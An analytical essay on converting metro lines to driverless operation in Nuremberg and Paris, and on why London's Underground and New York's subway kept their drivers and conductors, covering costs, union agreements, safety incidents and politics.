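Line 14 had no drivers to reassign, but an operator converting a line already in service has to install new equipment while trains keep running and find other work for the drivers. Nuremberg did this first, on its U2 line, which switched entirely to unattended operation in January 2010. Paris then did it on a much busier line.

### Nuremberg's shared tunnel

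Nuremberg's removal of drivers from U2 followed from its council's plan for a third metro line, U3. To save money, the council decided to run U3 trains through U2's tunnel in the city centre. KOINNO's *Prüfung und Beschaffung einer vollautomatischen U-Bahn durch die VAG Verkehrs-Aktiengesellschaft Nürnberg*, a procurement case study, explains that trains in the shared tunnel would then have to run two minutes apart or less, which only automatic operation could achieve. Stadt Nürnberg, the city government, puts the limit at one train every 200 seconds with drivers and every 100 seconds without them. Siemens, the supplier, expected to run a train every 150 seconds while driven and driverless trains shared the track, according to SCBIST's *Germany Launches First Automated Passenger Service* (2008). These intervals allow 18 trains an hour with drivers, 24 with a mixture and 36 without drivers,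 so two-thirds of the extra capacity would come only after U2 had lost its drivers too.

On 27 September 2000, after a feasibility study, Nuremberg's council voted to automate both lines. The city needed new trains anyway, because the old ones were not worth refitting. In *Aus SMARAGT wird RUBIN* (Schwarz 2005), Rainer Müller, technical director of the operator VAG, recalled that the step from there to an automatic system was fairly small.

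The federal and state governments also paid for most of the project. Schwarz puts the cost of the whole U3 project at €610 million, of which €110 million was for automation, including the work on U2. Subsidies covered 87.5 percent of the automatic track equipment, 85 percent of the tunnelling and half the cost of the trains. At the 87.5 percent rate, the city and VAG would have paid only about €14 million for automation. They did not need to save much on drivers' wages to recover that, so we can infer little from Nuremberg's decision about whether a city paying the full price would have done the same.

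VAG received only one usable bid, which did not meet its terms. It cancelled the tender, negotiated with the bidder over 20 rounds and awarded Siemens the contract in December 2001. SIGNAL's *Siemens erhält Auftrag für vollautomatische U-Bahn in Nürnberg* (2001) gives the value as about €185 million, including 30 trains. In 2005, VAG still hoped to open U3 in 2006 and finish converting U2 in 2007. METRO Magazine reported that Siemens then asked for another 12 to 15 months to develop and test the system. The work took even longer, and U3 carried its first passengers on 4 May 2008.

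### Driverless and driven trains on one track

From that day, driverless U3 trains alternated with driven U2 trains on 3.5 kilometres of shared track. This practice, called mixed running, became the standard way to convert a line without closing it. The operator replaces driven trains with driverless ones a few at a time, and the control centre supervises both until all the driven trains have been replaced.

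Müller (2009), in *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around*, reported that U3 was available to passengers 99 percent of the time. Some of its delays came from the driven trains on U2, and he concluded that two types of operation were "much harder to handle" than one.

VAG moved U2 over in stages:

- From August 2008, automatic trains ran on U2 on up to five nights a week, between one and four in the morning, with VAG staff on board who could intervene.
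- From January 2009, they also ran by day, without passengers, in between the normal trains. Each carried two test drivers.
- Independent assessors examined the system for the regional government of Middle Franconia, which supervised the railway's safety and had to approve it.
- On 28 September 2009, passengers boarded driverless trains on U2 for the first time. Railway Gazette reported that four of the eight trains in service on the line were automatic.
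- On 2 January 2010, VAG stopped using drivers on U2 altogether.

VAG's equipment was built for unattended operation, but at first VAG ran it with staff on board. When U3 opened, a member of VAG's new service staff rode on every driverless train, and this was still the case in March 2009. Müller wrote that these staff could usually deal with a door fault before passengers noticed it. VAG also put them on the first driverless trains on U2.

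### Nuremberg's drivers become service staff

VAG offered its drivers retraining. In 2005, three years before U3 opened, about 85 former drivers and workshop staff were already preparing for the new service role because automation would leave them less work. They would answer passengers' questions, help people with wheelchairs and pushchairs, check lifts and escalators, and drive broken-down trains off the line. Müller thought this last task was the least likely to arise. Stadt Nürnberg later confirmed that the drivers no longer needed on U2 had retrained as service staff.

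Staff then resumed some of the driver's work. When schools finished for the day, an employee stood at the middle of the platform at the main station with a handheld control, watched all the train's doors, waited for a gap in the crowd and pressed two buttons together to close them (VAG, 2013). VAG did this at the main station in the morning and at up to three stations after school, because the timetable did not allow enough time for so many passengers and the crowds varied from day to day. When the rush was over, the control centre switched automatic door closing back on.

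Crowding remained a problem in Nuremberg after the automated system was well established. In 2012, over 99 percent of trains on U2 and U3 were punctual, the lines' best result up to then. Ten years later, Oliver Früh of VAG still described big crowds as a limit of automation, in a talk reported in Deine Bahn's *Technologie nutzen, um handlungsfähig zu bleiben* (2024). The trains could close their own doors, but for a short time on school days VAG preferred to have a person decide when. This gave that person real control over the train, unlike a staff member who only rode on it.

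The control centre also became busier. Werner Frühwirth, a controller there, said in 2013 that it had more tasks on the automatic lines than on the line with drivers. During the school rush, for example, controllers slowed trains entering busy stations and held them there for up to twice as long.

### Building around a working line in Paris

In June 2009, 40 transport specialists from cities including Paris, London and Madrid met in Nuremberg to discuss how to automate existing lines. Paris was by then well into converting line 1. The boards of the RATP and of the regional transport authority, now Île-de-France Mobilités, had approved the automation in 2004. Line 1 was the network's oldest and busiest line, with about 750,000 passengers a day, and the RATP had to convert it without any major interruption to service.

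Heavy works on Line 1 in Paris lasted from September 2007 to April 2011. RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2025) counts 13,500 separate worksites, most of them at night. In a February 2012 progress report, published as Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), the line's operator said it had raised 51 platforms to the right height and fitted 54 sets of platform screen doors. It installed the last set of doors in April 2011, when drivers were still running every train.

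The RATP also changed the control centre in stages, planning five versions of its software: two for driven trains, two for a mix of driven and driverless trains, and one for a fully automatic line. Controllers therefore learned the new system while they could still call on drivers.

The RATP could not test the whole system on line 1 for long. Line 14 had run for six months without passengers before it opened. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012), from the department that managed the project, reports that line 1 had the equivalent of a single day. Some faults therefore appeared only once passengers were on board. Trains lost contact with the control system, or the system lost track of where they were. The doors, the power pick-ups and the bar that detects obstacles in front of the train also caused problems.

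The RATP relied on the safe state to make mixed running of driverless and driven trains acceptable. Staff who were in doubt were to cut power to the line without first looking for the cause. Mixed running also meant that drivers sometimes had to walk on the tracks while driverless trains were moving there, a danger that is lower on both ordinary lines and fully converted ones.

### The first three months of mixed running

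Driverless trains began carrying passengers on line 1 on 3 November 2011. They made 1,027 round trips over 19 days that month and 3,199 over 30 days in January. By the end of January, 18 of the planned 45 driverless trains were in service. As the new trains arrived, the RATP moved the older ones, which needed drivers, to line 4.

The change left passengers with fewer peak trains. In November 2011 the line ran 79.1 percent of its planned peak service, compared with 91.5 percent for 2011 as a whole. Because the yearly figure includes November and December, this comparison understates the fall. If every month counts equally and both figures use the same measure, the months before mixed running averaged about 93 percent. Peak service recovered to 85.3 percent in December, then fluctuated in January before reaching 91.1 percent in the fourth week.

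The project managers attributed this pattern to running driven and automatic trains on the same line. Delays are frequent but usually short with driven trains, and rare but usually long with automatic ones, so a mixed line gets both kinds. They also found that, despite the lack of testing, the new system was becoming reliable about as fast as line 14's had, but that each failure on line 1 affected far more people.

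When a new type of fault appeared, the RATP first worked out the cause and then introduced temporary rules to keep the line safe until the supplier could correct the software. Engineers tested each correction at night or on Sunday mornings. According to the progress report, having to work under the extra rules caused organisational tensions and even tensions with the workforce. When a new version arrived, the operating staff had to learn how it behaved.

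Passengers do not seem to have protested much about any of this. The line received 346 complaints in 2011, slightly fewer than in either of the two previous years, although only two months of that year had mixed running.

Automation already allowed the RATP to add trains at short notice without finding a driver for each one. On the evening of 9 January 2012, trouble on the RER A, the regional railway that runs alongside much of line 1, sent large numbers of extra passengers to the metro. Between 8.15 and 10 p.m., line 1 ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16.

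The plan was to run only driverless trains in the evenings from March 2012, at weekends from July and at all times from December. The RATP completed the conversion that year. According to its 2025 brochure, regularity rose from 79 percent before automation to 98 percent afterwards. The 79 percent figure is doubtful, because peak service had been above 91 percent in each of the three years to 2011. It matches the figure for November 2011, the worst month of the changeover. The brochure may use a different measure of regularity, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gain.

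### What the RATP paid for consent

The RATP signed three agreements with its staff over line 1, and later two amendments. Île-de-France Mobilités describes them as necessary to carry out the project without disrupting service. The amendments show that the company had to keep negotiating as the project developed. The progress report gives the number of agreements but not their terms. The agreements are better evidence that both sides wanted to avoid a stoppage than that the unions had come to like driverless trains.

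The line gained 42 operations supervisors and 16 line assistants, who joined the staff dealing with incidents along the route. Newly qualified supervisors trained for 144 days and experienced ones for 111. Training all 42 therefore took between about 4,700 and 6,000 working days, a considerable expense before the line had saved anything on drivers.

A driverless line needs supervisors, since somebody has to reach a stopped train. But the supervisory grade was also useful in negotiations, as it had been on line 14. The progress report does not give the number of former drivers among the 42 supervisors on line 1.

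By February 2012, 95 percent of line 1's remaining drivers had only recently qualified. The RATP called this atypical and planned to move the drivers to other lines as driverless trains arrived. Experienced drivers had probably already moved elsewhere, and the RATP had filled their places with beginners. If so, most people with long careers on line 1 had left before the first driverless train replaced anybody, and those who remained had little reason to defend their posts there, especially as they could use their training on another line.

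This also meant that the busiest line in Paris ran with inexperienced drivers during its hardest months. That may explain part of the drop in peak service in November, but the operator's figures do not separate the effects of new drivers and faulty equipment.

Nuremberg and Paris made broadly the same bargain with their drivers. Neither planned to dismiss those it displaced. Both moved them gradually and created new jobs on the converted line, including supervisory posts in Paris. In exchange, the operators hoped to keep the trains running during the conversion. They had to wait for much of the saving until they could recruit fewer new drivers, because a driver who moves to another line still draws a salary.

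This arrangement protects drivers from dismissal but does not preserve their posts, so a union can see every member redeployed and still have fewer drivers ten years later. The union also loses some of its power to stop the service. Line 14, for example, kept running in 2007 during strikes elsewhere. A drivers' union therefore has good reasons to resist conversion even if nobody is dismissed, although the RATP's accounts of its conversions do not give the unions' actual objections. An earlier dispute suggests that job security was not their only concern. In the 1970s the drivers' union SAT opposed a plan to automate the work done at station stops, even though it would not have reduced staffing.

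### Line 4 and line 13

The RATP began work on line 4, the second busiest, in 2016. According to RATP's *La ligne 4 automatisée entre dans une nouvelle ère* (2024), Île-de-France Mobilités paid the full cost of the conversion, about €480 million. The RATP therefore did not have to pay to replace its own drivers, whereas in Nuremberg VAG paid €140 million of the project's €610 million, according to KOINNO.

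The RATP applied lessons from line 1 when it converted line 4. Sandrine Sérouart, who directed the project, said that because of a new installation method, all 1,062 platform doors worked on the first morning after installation. The RATP also tested for much longer than it had on line 1. From mid-June 2022, driverless trains ran without passengers outside the busiest hours, with a supervisor on board, and in September the first four began carrying passengers. All trains on line 4 have been automatic since 17 December 2023.

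| Line | Project begins | First driverless trains with passengers | All trains driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg U2 | Council vote, September 2000 | September 2009 | January 2010 |
| Paris line 1 | Board approval, 2004 | November 2011 | 2012 |
| Paris line 4 | Start of works, 2016 | September 2022 | December 2023 |
| Paris line 13 | Authority's vote, December 2022 | End of 2032 (planned) | By 2035 (planned) |

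Mixed running took about 15 months on line 4, slightly longer than the RATP had planned for line 1, so experience did not shorten it. Nuremberg needed only about three months on U2, but it had a much smaller fleet to change over and had already practised for more than a year on the section shared with U3.

Line 13 will take longer still. Île-de-France Mobilités voted to automate it on 7 December 2022, and Siemens Mobility (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had won the contract for the control system. The contract covers a new control centre, training for the staff who will run it and equipment for 66 trains. The announcement gives no price.

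In late 2026 line 13 still runs at GoA2, with a driver on every train. New trains are due from 2027, and drivers will operate them for about five years before the first of them run without drivers at the end of 2032. RATP expects to finish the conversion by 2035.

Paris has already converted two lines with the same supplier, but ten years will still pass between the decision and the first driverless train. Proof that the technology works has not made this stage faster. The delay makes redeployment easier because drivers have a decade to retire or transfer. However, the arrival of new trains and the replacement of the control system explain much of the timetable. Neither RATP nor Siemens Mobility presents it as a concession to the unions or reports what the unions think of the plan.

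The RATP also still has other driving jobs for drivers whose lines are automated. It expects to operate 11 lines in Paris with drivers in 2027 and 5 without. But Île-de-France Mobilités has named lines 7 and 8 as further candidates for automation, and each conversion will leave fewer driving jobs for the drivers displaced by the next one.

### Conversions elsewhere, and a line that kept its drivers

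Operators in other cities are now converting old lines to unattended operation too. *Metro Automation*, a study by the operators' group Community of Metros, lists Madrid's line 6 among several such conversions. It treats staffing as one of the main things to prepare, along with platform doors and emergencies. Madrid, like Paris, is converting one line of a large network, so its drivers could in principle move to other lines.

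Reassigning drivers will be harder in Copenhagen. Agora Verkehrswende's *Deutschland als Leitmarkt und Leitanbieter für autonomen öffentlichen Nahverkehr* reports that the city is refitting its entire suburban railway, the S-train, for automation. Drivers will not be able to move to another S-train line when theirs is automated, so the operator will have to offer them different work or rely on retirements.

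Nuremberg has not converted U1, its oldest line. VAG already had the technology, a workforce used to it and retrained drivers who could vouch for the company's promises, but its detailed study found that automating U1 would not make economic sense under the conditions at the time. The main reason for automating U2 had been to fit a second line's trains through its tunnel, and U1 had no such need. VAG has still kept the option open. Its new trains, which it expects to last 40 years, have removable driver's cabs, and space and cable routes for automatic control equipment.

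## Why London kept its drivers, 1968 to 2026

VAG did not automate Nuremberg's U1 because the line had no need that justified the expense. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, has reached a similar conclusion about its whole network, although ministers repeatedly pressed it to reconsider.

On most Underground lines, the trains already drive themselves. *What is GoA?* (CLondoner92, 2026), a blogger's guide to London's trains, lists the Victoria, Central, Northern, Jubilee, Circle, District, Hammersmith & City and Metropolitan lines. Each train on these lines still has a driver in the cab, as Victoria line trains did in 1968. On the Piccadilly, Bakerloo and Waterloo & City lines, drivers still drive the trains manually.

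London has lost little capacity by keeping its drivers. The Victoria line runs a train every 100 seconds with drivers, an interval that Nuremberg's city government said it could achieve only without them. *How to end the Tube strike pain* (Springbett, 2026), which argues for driverless trains, reports that TfL made this point against automation. New signalling and automatic driving can allow a busy line to run more trains with a driver still in the cab.

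### Deep tunnels and curved platforms

Much of the Underground runs through deep, narrow tunnels with one track in each. TfL's August 2020 business case for driverless trains, which Hawkins summarises in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, contrasts these tunnels with line 1 in Paris, where the tunnels are shallow and wide enough for two tracks, the stations are close together and most of the platforms are straight. London's deep tunnels have no walkways, so passengers on a stranded train have to climb down from the end and walk along the track. Some of the stations are far apart, so station staff may need a long time to reach the passengers.

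In 2022 Seb Dance, London's deputy mayor for transport, told the London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, that driverless trains on these lines would need walkways and emergency access points, and so "an entire tunnel widening project" (Talora, *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*). But the lack of a walkway is mainly an obstacle to running trains with no staff on board. An attendant could lead passengers out as a driver does now, and the 2020 business case suggested keeping one on each train.

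The platforms are a problem for attended operation too, because any driverless train would need screen doors, according to the business case. Platform heights vary, and there are large gaps between some platforms and the trains. At Bank station the platforms curve sharply. A straight carriage briefly overlaps the platform edge as it rounds a curve, so it would hit a barrier placed right at the edge. A barrier set further back would leave a space where someone could be trapped. Bull points out that Bank's builders could not have put the station there without the curves.

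Docklands trains, which carry an attendant, also stop at an open platform at Bank. According to the business case, the Docklands railway is still allowed to do this because it predates the current rules, and it is much less crowded. Its ten busiest pairs of stations had about 28 percent as many boardings as the Underground's ten busiest pairs.

New tunnels do not always lead to driverless trains. The central section of the Elizabeth line, which opened in 2022, has platform screen doors and the other equipment that driverless trains need. Its trains still have drivers because they continue onto ordinary main-line railways towards Heathrow, Reading and Shenfield.

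### Turnham Green

Turnham Green, in west London, has platforms that would suit screen doors well. However, District and Piccadilly line trains may both have to use the same platform, and their doors are in different places. If engineers match the openings in the barrier to one line's trains, some doors on the other line's trains will face solid panels, and that line can no longer use the platform.

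Buying identical trains for both lines would be difficult because Piccadilly trains must fit through small deep tunnels elsewhere. Leaving the platform edge open would conflict with British rules, which require screen doors on new unattended lines. Bull finds similar conflicts at Acton Town, Ealing Common and between Rayners Lane and Uxbridge, and a solution for one station might not work at the next.

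The 2020 business case assumed that trains would still have drivers on the Uxbridge branch, on the Bakerloo line to Harrow and Wealdstone, on the Metropolitan line to Amersham and Chesham, and on the District line to Richmond. A driverless train would have to pick up a driver before it entered one of these sections, and the business case forecast delays while the crew changed over and the equipment reset. After paying for the conversion, TfL would still need a pool of drivers for the outer ends of these lines.

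The Waterloo & City line has no such difficulty. It has two stations, four platforms and five trains, and no other line uses its track.

### Johnson's promises as mayor

In 2010 Conservatives on the London Assembly asked for driverless trains. Boris Johnson, the Conservative mayor, replied, "I would rather prioritise capacity." By March 2012 he was running for re-election and had changed his position, saying that a second term would give him a mandate for trains with "train captains" like those on the Docklands railway. The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground* describes this as a pledge for driverless trains within a decade.

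Johnson won, and that October TfL told the Assembly that no driverless train would run before he left office (Hoscik, 2012, *TfL: No driverless Tubes until after Boris has left City Hall*). He had promised attended operation. In 2014 a long-term plan for London's infrastructure went further, proposing unattended operation and screen doors on the Central and Piccadilly lines.

From about 2010, TfL planned matching trains and signalling for the Piccadilly, Bakerloo, Central and Waterloo & City lines. This would have made driverless operation possible on all of them except the Bakerloo, which shares tracks with other railways. Then government funding shrank. In 2018 TfL ordered new trains for the Piccadilly line, with options for the other three, but put off the new signalling. This account comes from TfL's answer to a freedom of information request, reproduced in *The Funding Challenges Preventing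 the Original Launch Dates for the New Tube* (CLondoner92, 2026).

Sadiq Khan, the Labour politician who succeeded Johnson in 2016, was more hostile to driverless trains. In 2018 he called them "madness" and said that risking safety to save money was reckless, but added that he would consider any savings that were safe.

### What the 2020 study found

The pandemic left TfL dependent on emergency money from the government, which agreed a £1.6 billion rescue in May 2020. In July, Johnson, by then prime minister, visited the site of a new Siemens train factory in Yorkshire. He said London should no longer be "the prisoners of the unions" and that driverless trains should be a condition of TfL's next funding settlement.

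TfL wrote its business case for a government-commissioned review of its finances by the accountants KPMG. In late October somebody leaked it to ASLEF, the train drivers' union. According to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*, the business case put the capital cost of GoA4 across the network at over £7 billion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would recover only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion.

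The savings were small partly because every train would still carry a staff member. *Driverless Tube trains 'would cost £7bn and still require onboard operator'* (Batchelor, 2020) calls this person a train operator, while Hawkins describes an attendant with fewer qualifications than a driver. Maintaining the extra safety systems, cameras and fencing would also cancel out savings on staff.

Richard Tracey, a Conservative member of the Assembly, had earlier argued that driverless trains would cut the £141 million a year that London spent on drivers' wages, the local politics site MayorWatch reported. Even if London had saved the full amount, the savings would have taken about 50 years to reach £7 billion. Drivers' pay has risen since then, which shortens that period, but paying attendants would lengthen it.

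The business case found benefits for passengers, but most came from installing screen doors and closing the gaps between platforms and trains, which TfL could do without removing drivers. TfL also expected driverless lines to recover faster from disruption and suffer fewer staff errors. But stops would take longer, because each train would have to wait for the screen doors to open and close and for the devices that bridge the gap to extend and retract.

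The study's most favourable finding was that driverless operation would be "reasonable value for money" if TfL introduced it together with new trains and an upgrade of the line. Fitting it to existing trains and equipment would be much worse value because it would cost more, carry more risk and leave fewer years of use. The Waterloo & City, Central and Bakerloo lines had some of the stronger cases because renewals were planned there. Paris is also combining automation with renewal on line 13.

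A project can be good value for money without paying for itself, because the calculation includes benefits to passengers, such as greater safety, that TfL does not receive as income. No line in the study would have covered its costs over the life of the equipment. Other public bodies paid most or all of the costs in Nuremberg and on line 4 in Paris, whereas TfL depended mainly on fares.

### From a funding condition to the end of the work

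On 1 June 2021 the government gave TfL just over £1 billion and required it to work on driverless trains. Khan called the short-term deal a "sticking plaster" (Topham, 2021, *TfL cash boost made dependent on driverless tube trains*). The government asked for progress towards converting at least one line to GoA3, "subject to a viable business case", so, like Johnson in 2012, it was asking for trains with an attendant on board. TfL and the Department for Transport had a year to make the full case for converting the Waterloo & City line, and 18 months for the Piccadilly line.

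TfL also had to look for alternatives to platform screen doors, which suggests that the government knew about problems like the one at Turnham Green. But Bull notes that the settlement did not address the new signalling that the Piccadilly line needed, which TfL had shelved for lack of money. In March 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would help pay for driverless trains. The minister replied that officials were preparing a recommendation, but committed no money (Parallel Parliament, *London Underground*, 2022).

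A longer funding deal in August 2022 again required TfL to provide evidence. That October Andy Byford, TfL's outgoing commissioner, told the Assembly he saw no prospect of driverless trains in the short or medium term. He said it would be "a folly" to start on them before the remaining lines had modern signalling. TfL would still do the studies the deal required, he said, but spending much time or money on them would be a waste. Managers in Paris had told a visiting TfL team that they could not have justified adding driverless operation in the way the British government proposed.

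TfL's next assessment, in April 2023, found no insurmountable technical or operational barrier. According to CLondoner92's summary, a conversion would take about a decade and would have to coincide with new trains and signalling. A staff member would stay on every train for the foreseeable future. A gradual upgrade would bring high economic value but still lose money.

Khan ended the work in late 2024, after Labour replaced the Conservatives in national government. He said in a written answer that driverless trains would cost billions of pounds per line and that the work "shouldn't be progressed any further". *The cost of driverless tube trains* (CyclingSid, 2025), a forum post quoting the transport site IanVisits, gives Khan's figures for three lines.

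| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 2020 | Capital cost of GoA4 | Over £7 billion |
| Whole network, 2020 | Net cost after revenue and savings | £5.6 billion |
| Bakerloo line, 2024 | Conversion of the line | £4.4 billion |
| Central line, 2024 | Conversion of the line | £10 billion |
| Piccadilly line, 2024 | Conversion, on top of trains already ordered | £4.9 billion |

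The estimates for the three lines total £19.3 billion, far more than the 2020 estimate of £7 billion for the entire network. Some of the difference may reflect what the estimates cover rather than rising costs. Finn Brennan, ASLEF's organiser on the Underground, described the £7 billion as additional to the cost of upgrading the lines. The later estimates probably include much of that cost, because Khan said that a conversion should coincide with new trains, signalling and screen doors, and only the Piccadilly estimate explicitly excludes trains.

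Springbett doubts the London cost figures because converting line 1 in Paris cost only €600 million. The gap is large enough to justify questioning them, but line 1 has wider tunnels and straighter platforms, so its cost is a poor guide to what converting the Central line would cost.

ASLEF, the train drivers' union, and RMT, a transport union that also represents many drivers, opposed driverless trains throughout. TfL may have expected strikes if it went ahead, but the reasons it published for not going ahead were about cost. The plans ended before there was a conversion for either union to strike over.

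### The unions' safety argument

In July 2012 the RMT said it had an internal document outlining a plan for driverless trains on the Jubilee line within three years. Its leader, Bob Crow, warned that the trains would leave Londoners "riding a daily death trap", according to BBC News' *TfL denies driverless Tube train trial on London Underground* (2012). TfL denied that it was testing driverless trains. Conservatives replied that 25 cities already had them, and Tracey later pointed to the Docklands railway, Paris, Copenhagen and Vancouver.

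Crow's general claim is hard to defend, because those examples show that driverless trains can be safe. But they leave open whether trains could run safely without drivers in London's existing tunnels and at its open platforms. TfL itself said in 2020 that its drivers had a "fundamental safety-critical role".

That protection can be unreliable. On 26 December 2023, Brian Mitchell, aged 72, fell onto the Jubilee line track at Stratford station while drunk and was hit by four trains. Trains on the line drive automatically, but all four had drivers. *Coroner warns Transport Secretary and London Mayor* (2026), by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, reports that an inquest jury found three of the drivers did not see him. The fourth did, but froze and did not brake before the train hit him.

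The coroner noted that no equipment detects people on the track there, so the system depends on drivers watching closely and overriding the automatic controls. Leigh Day says he confirmed that automatic driving had probably contributed to the death. TfL and Mayor of London (2026) replied that accident investigators at RAIB had called automatic driving only a possible factor and had not found that the first collision could probably have been avoided. RAIB still asked London Underground to study how "underload", or having too little to do, affects drivers of automatic trains (RAIB, *Recommendation Status Report*, 2025).

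The accident weakens the claim that a person in the cab is enough protection. But it does not support removing the driver without other changes, because nothing else at that platform could have spotted Mitchell. Screen doors would make such a fall much less likely whether or not the train had a driver.

Public fear does not seem to be a major obstacle. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving Tube train, especially with a staff member on board.

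### New trains and a strike in late 2026

TfL said in May 2026 that it had no plans for driverless trains on any Underground line. It has ordered 94 new trains for the Piccadilly line and expects the first to enter service between December 2026 and June 2027. Siemens designed them so that TfL could convert them to driverless operation later, but for now drivers will operate them by hand under the existing signalling. TfL's *Piccadilly Line Upgrade Programme* (2025) says that new signalling is neither authorised nor funded, and that the trains and related works will probably cost more than the approved £2.99 billion.

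TfL is therefore replacing the trains without the signalling and screen doors that its study proposed installing with them. The new trains are designed to be convertible, so converting them later should cost less than converting the old ones. But the longer TfL waits for signalling money, the fewer years of use the new trains will have left, and the study gave short remaining life as one reason against converting existing trains.

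Drivers went on strike at noon on 26 November 2026 in a dispute over working hours. Xinhua's *Tube drivers in London begin 24-hour strike* (2026) reported that talks between RMT and TfL over a voluntary four-day week had failed. Challoner's *London cannot afford an 'Autumn of Discontent' of Tube strikes* (2026) noted that ASLEF had accepted TfL's offer and called it the biggest improvement in drivers' working conditions for decades.

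RMT objected to longer shifts, earlier starts, later finishes and changes at short notice. It also said drivers who refused the new arrangements could have to move to another depot. In *Tube drivers' strike to go ahead*, the union accuses management of trying to get more work out of fewer drivers, but it does not mention automation. It has called seven more 24-hour strikes between 17 December and 25 February 2027.

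## Why New York kept two-person crews, 1990s to 2026

Nearly every New York subway train still has an operator in the front cab and a conductor who works the doors. The only other American metro with both is PATH, which links Manhattan with New Jersey. Other old systems once had a second crew member too, but their drivers took over the doors. Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025), from four business and watchdog groups in New York, lists Philadelphia (1984), Chicago (1998), London (by 2000) and Boston (2012).

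### What the conductor does

The conductor's job dates from the elevated railways of the 1870s, according to *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders* by the Effective Transit Alliance, a group that campaigns for better service. Those trains, and the first subway trains of 1904, needed someone at the end of every car to open the doors by hand. In the 1920s new equipment let one person work all the doors on a train, and this saving in labour had reduced crews to two across the whole system by the 1930s.

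Newer equipment has taken over more of the crew's work. Recent trains make their own announcements, and conductors, who once moved through the train and met passengers, now stay in closed cabs. On the L and 7 lines, new signalling lets the trains drive themselves. Nessen (2026) reports in *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes* that operators on these lines have few duties left and must press a button every 20 seconds to show that they are alert. The conductor still opens and closes the doors at every stop. In normal running, the conductor on an L train controls more than the operator, who matters mainly when the automatic system fails.

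### Short trains and quiet hours

The transit authority was already considering one-person operation in 1962, the year it put an automatic train on the 42nd Street shuttle, according to *The Track to Fiscal Stability* (Armlovich, 2021), a policy brief for the Citizens Budget Commission, which monitors public spending in New York. The authority is now part of the state-run Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA).

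Sources disagree about when one-person trains began running regularly. The Effective Transit Alliance says the authority began taking conductors off its shuttles in 1997, but a later letter it signed, *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing* (2026), gives 1996. Streetsblog's *Hochul Vetoed Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* gives 2005, which is too late for the shuttles and probably refers to a trial on the L line. The alliance also says that the G line's weekend and late-night trains lost their conductors in 2018. But Newman (2006) reported that weekend G trains were running without conductors in February 2006, so the 2018 date must refer to a later change. It is safest to say that the practice began on shuttles in the mid-1990s and had reached the G line by early 2006.

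One-person trains now run on all the shuttles and on parts of the A, G, M and 5 lines, mostly at night and at weekends. A typical one has four or five cars and is about 90 metres long, half the length of the subway's longest trains. The Effective Transit Alliance argues that an operator watching the doors of such a train has no harder a task than a conductor near the middle of a full-length one, who has to look along half the train in each direction.

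An agreement between the MTA and Local 100, the New York branch of the Transport Workers Union (TWU), set these limits. According to Newman, it restricted one-person operation to trains shorter than the usual eight cars and to less busy times, such as nights and weekends.

### The L line and the arbitrator

Once the L had its new signalling, the MTA tried to go beyond those limits, and in 2005 it ran L trains without conductors for several months. METRO Magazine reported that union members handed out leaflets at stations along the line before the change, and that Roger Toussaint, the president of Local 100, called the plan "a dangerous gamble". The MTA put cameras on the platforms and screens at the ends so that an operator in the front cab could see every door.

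On 29 August 2005 an arbitrator, Richard Adelman, ordered the conductors back. On 8 February 2006 he ruled against the MTA again, finding that its plan to stop using conductors would violate its agreement with the union. His decision rested on the contract, although Toussaint welcomed it as a victory for safety and MTA officials had testified that one operator could run the trains safely. Armlovich summarises the L ruling as a finding that the MTA had not properly bargained for the change.

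The trial therefore ended without settling whether a full-length L train was safe with one person on board. Years later, according to *Pondering the case for (or against) OPTO* (Kabak, 2013), the MTA dismissed Adelman, who had often sided with the union. By then, different managers had passed up another chance.

### A concession that management gave back

In 2008 contract talks, the MTA asked for the right to run one-person trains on the L and 7 lines, and the union tentatively agreed. *MTA TWU contract the tale of one person train operation*, from the Empire Center, a think tank that favoured the change, reports that this was in exchange for an extra $2 an hour for operators working alone and a few other things. The talks went to arbitration, and the MTA then withdrew its request.

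The MTA had hoped to get health care concessions in return. The arbitrators found "no evidence" of any such exchange, Grynbaum (2009) reported, and the MTA ended up with neither. The workers got an 11.1 percent raise over three years, according to Vantuono.

The MTA also argued that the deal would now cost more than it saved. The union had raised its demand to $4 an hour, and the MTA would have needed 40 more supervisors. The Empire Center accepts that this might have been true while surplus conductors were still on the payroll. But a conductor earned about $21 an hour, so once those conductors had left or changed jobs, the MTA would have saved about $17 an hour in wages on each train. The arbitrators awarded the 40 supervisors anyway.

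Armlovich dates the withdrawal to 2012 but cites a ruling from August 2009. Grynbaum wrote that the MTA would have to wait until at least 2012 to try again, which may explain the later date.

In 2008 the union's leaders were willing to give up the conductor on two lines for a modest return, which suggests that the union's opposition was not absolute. One-person operation also ranked low among management's goals, since the MTA was prepared to drop it in exchange for savings on health care.

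### The bill of 2025

Supporters of two-person crews also tried to put them into law. The Effective Transit Alliance says legislators first introduced such a bill in 1995 and have introduced versions of it in every session since 2009. The Assembly passed the latest version on 9 June 2025 by 144 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it four days later by 57 to 2.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4091* (2025) would have required a conductor on any train with "more than two cars attached to the engine", although news reports described it as covering trains of two or more cars. It would have ended almost all of the one-person operation that the union had already accepted. The Franklin Avenue shuttle was exempt because it ran with two cars, but the MTA was about to add a third.

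The bill's findings make the case for conductors as first responders who could save lives in a tunnel, on a bridge or in a terrorist attack, citing the attacks of September 2001 and a later plot against the subway. They also estimate that more than 10,000 passengers board each rush-hour train. The Effective Transit Alliance calculates that the largest trains hold at most 2,436 people, less than a quarter of that number. It also notes that the sponsors' supporting memo ended with a warning about lost jobs, which the group considers the real motive.

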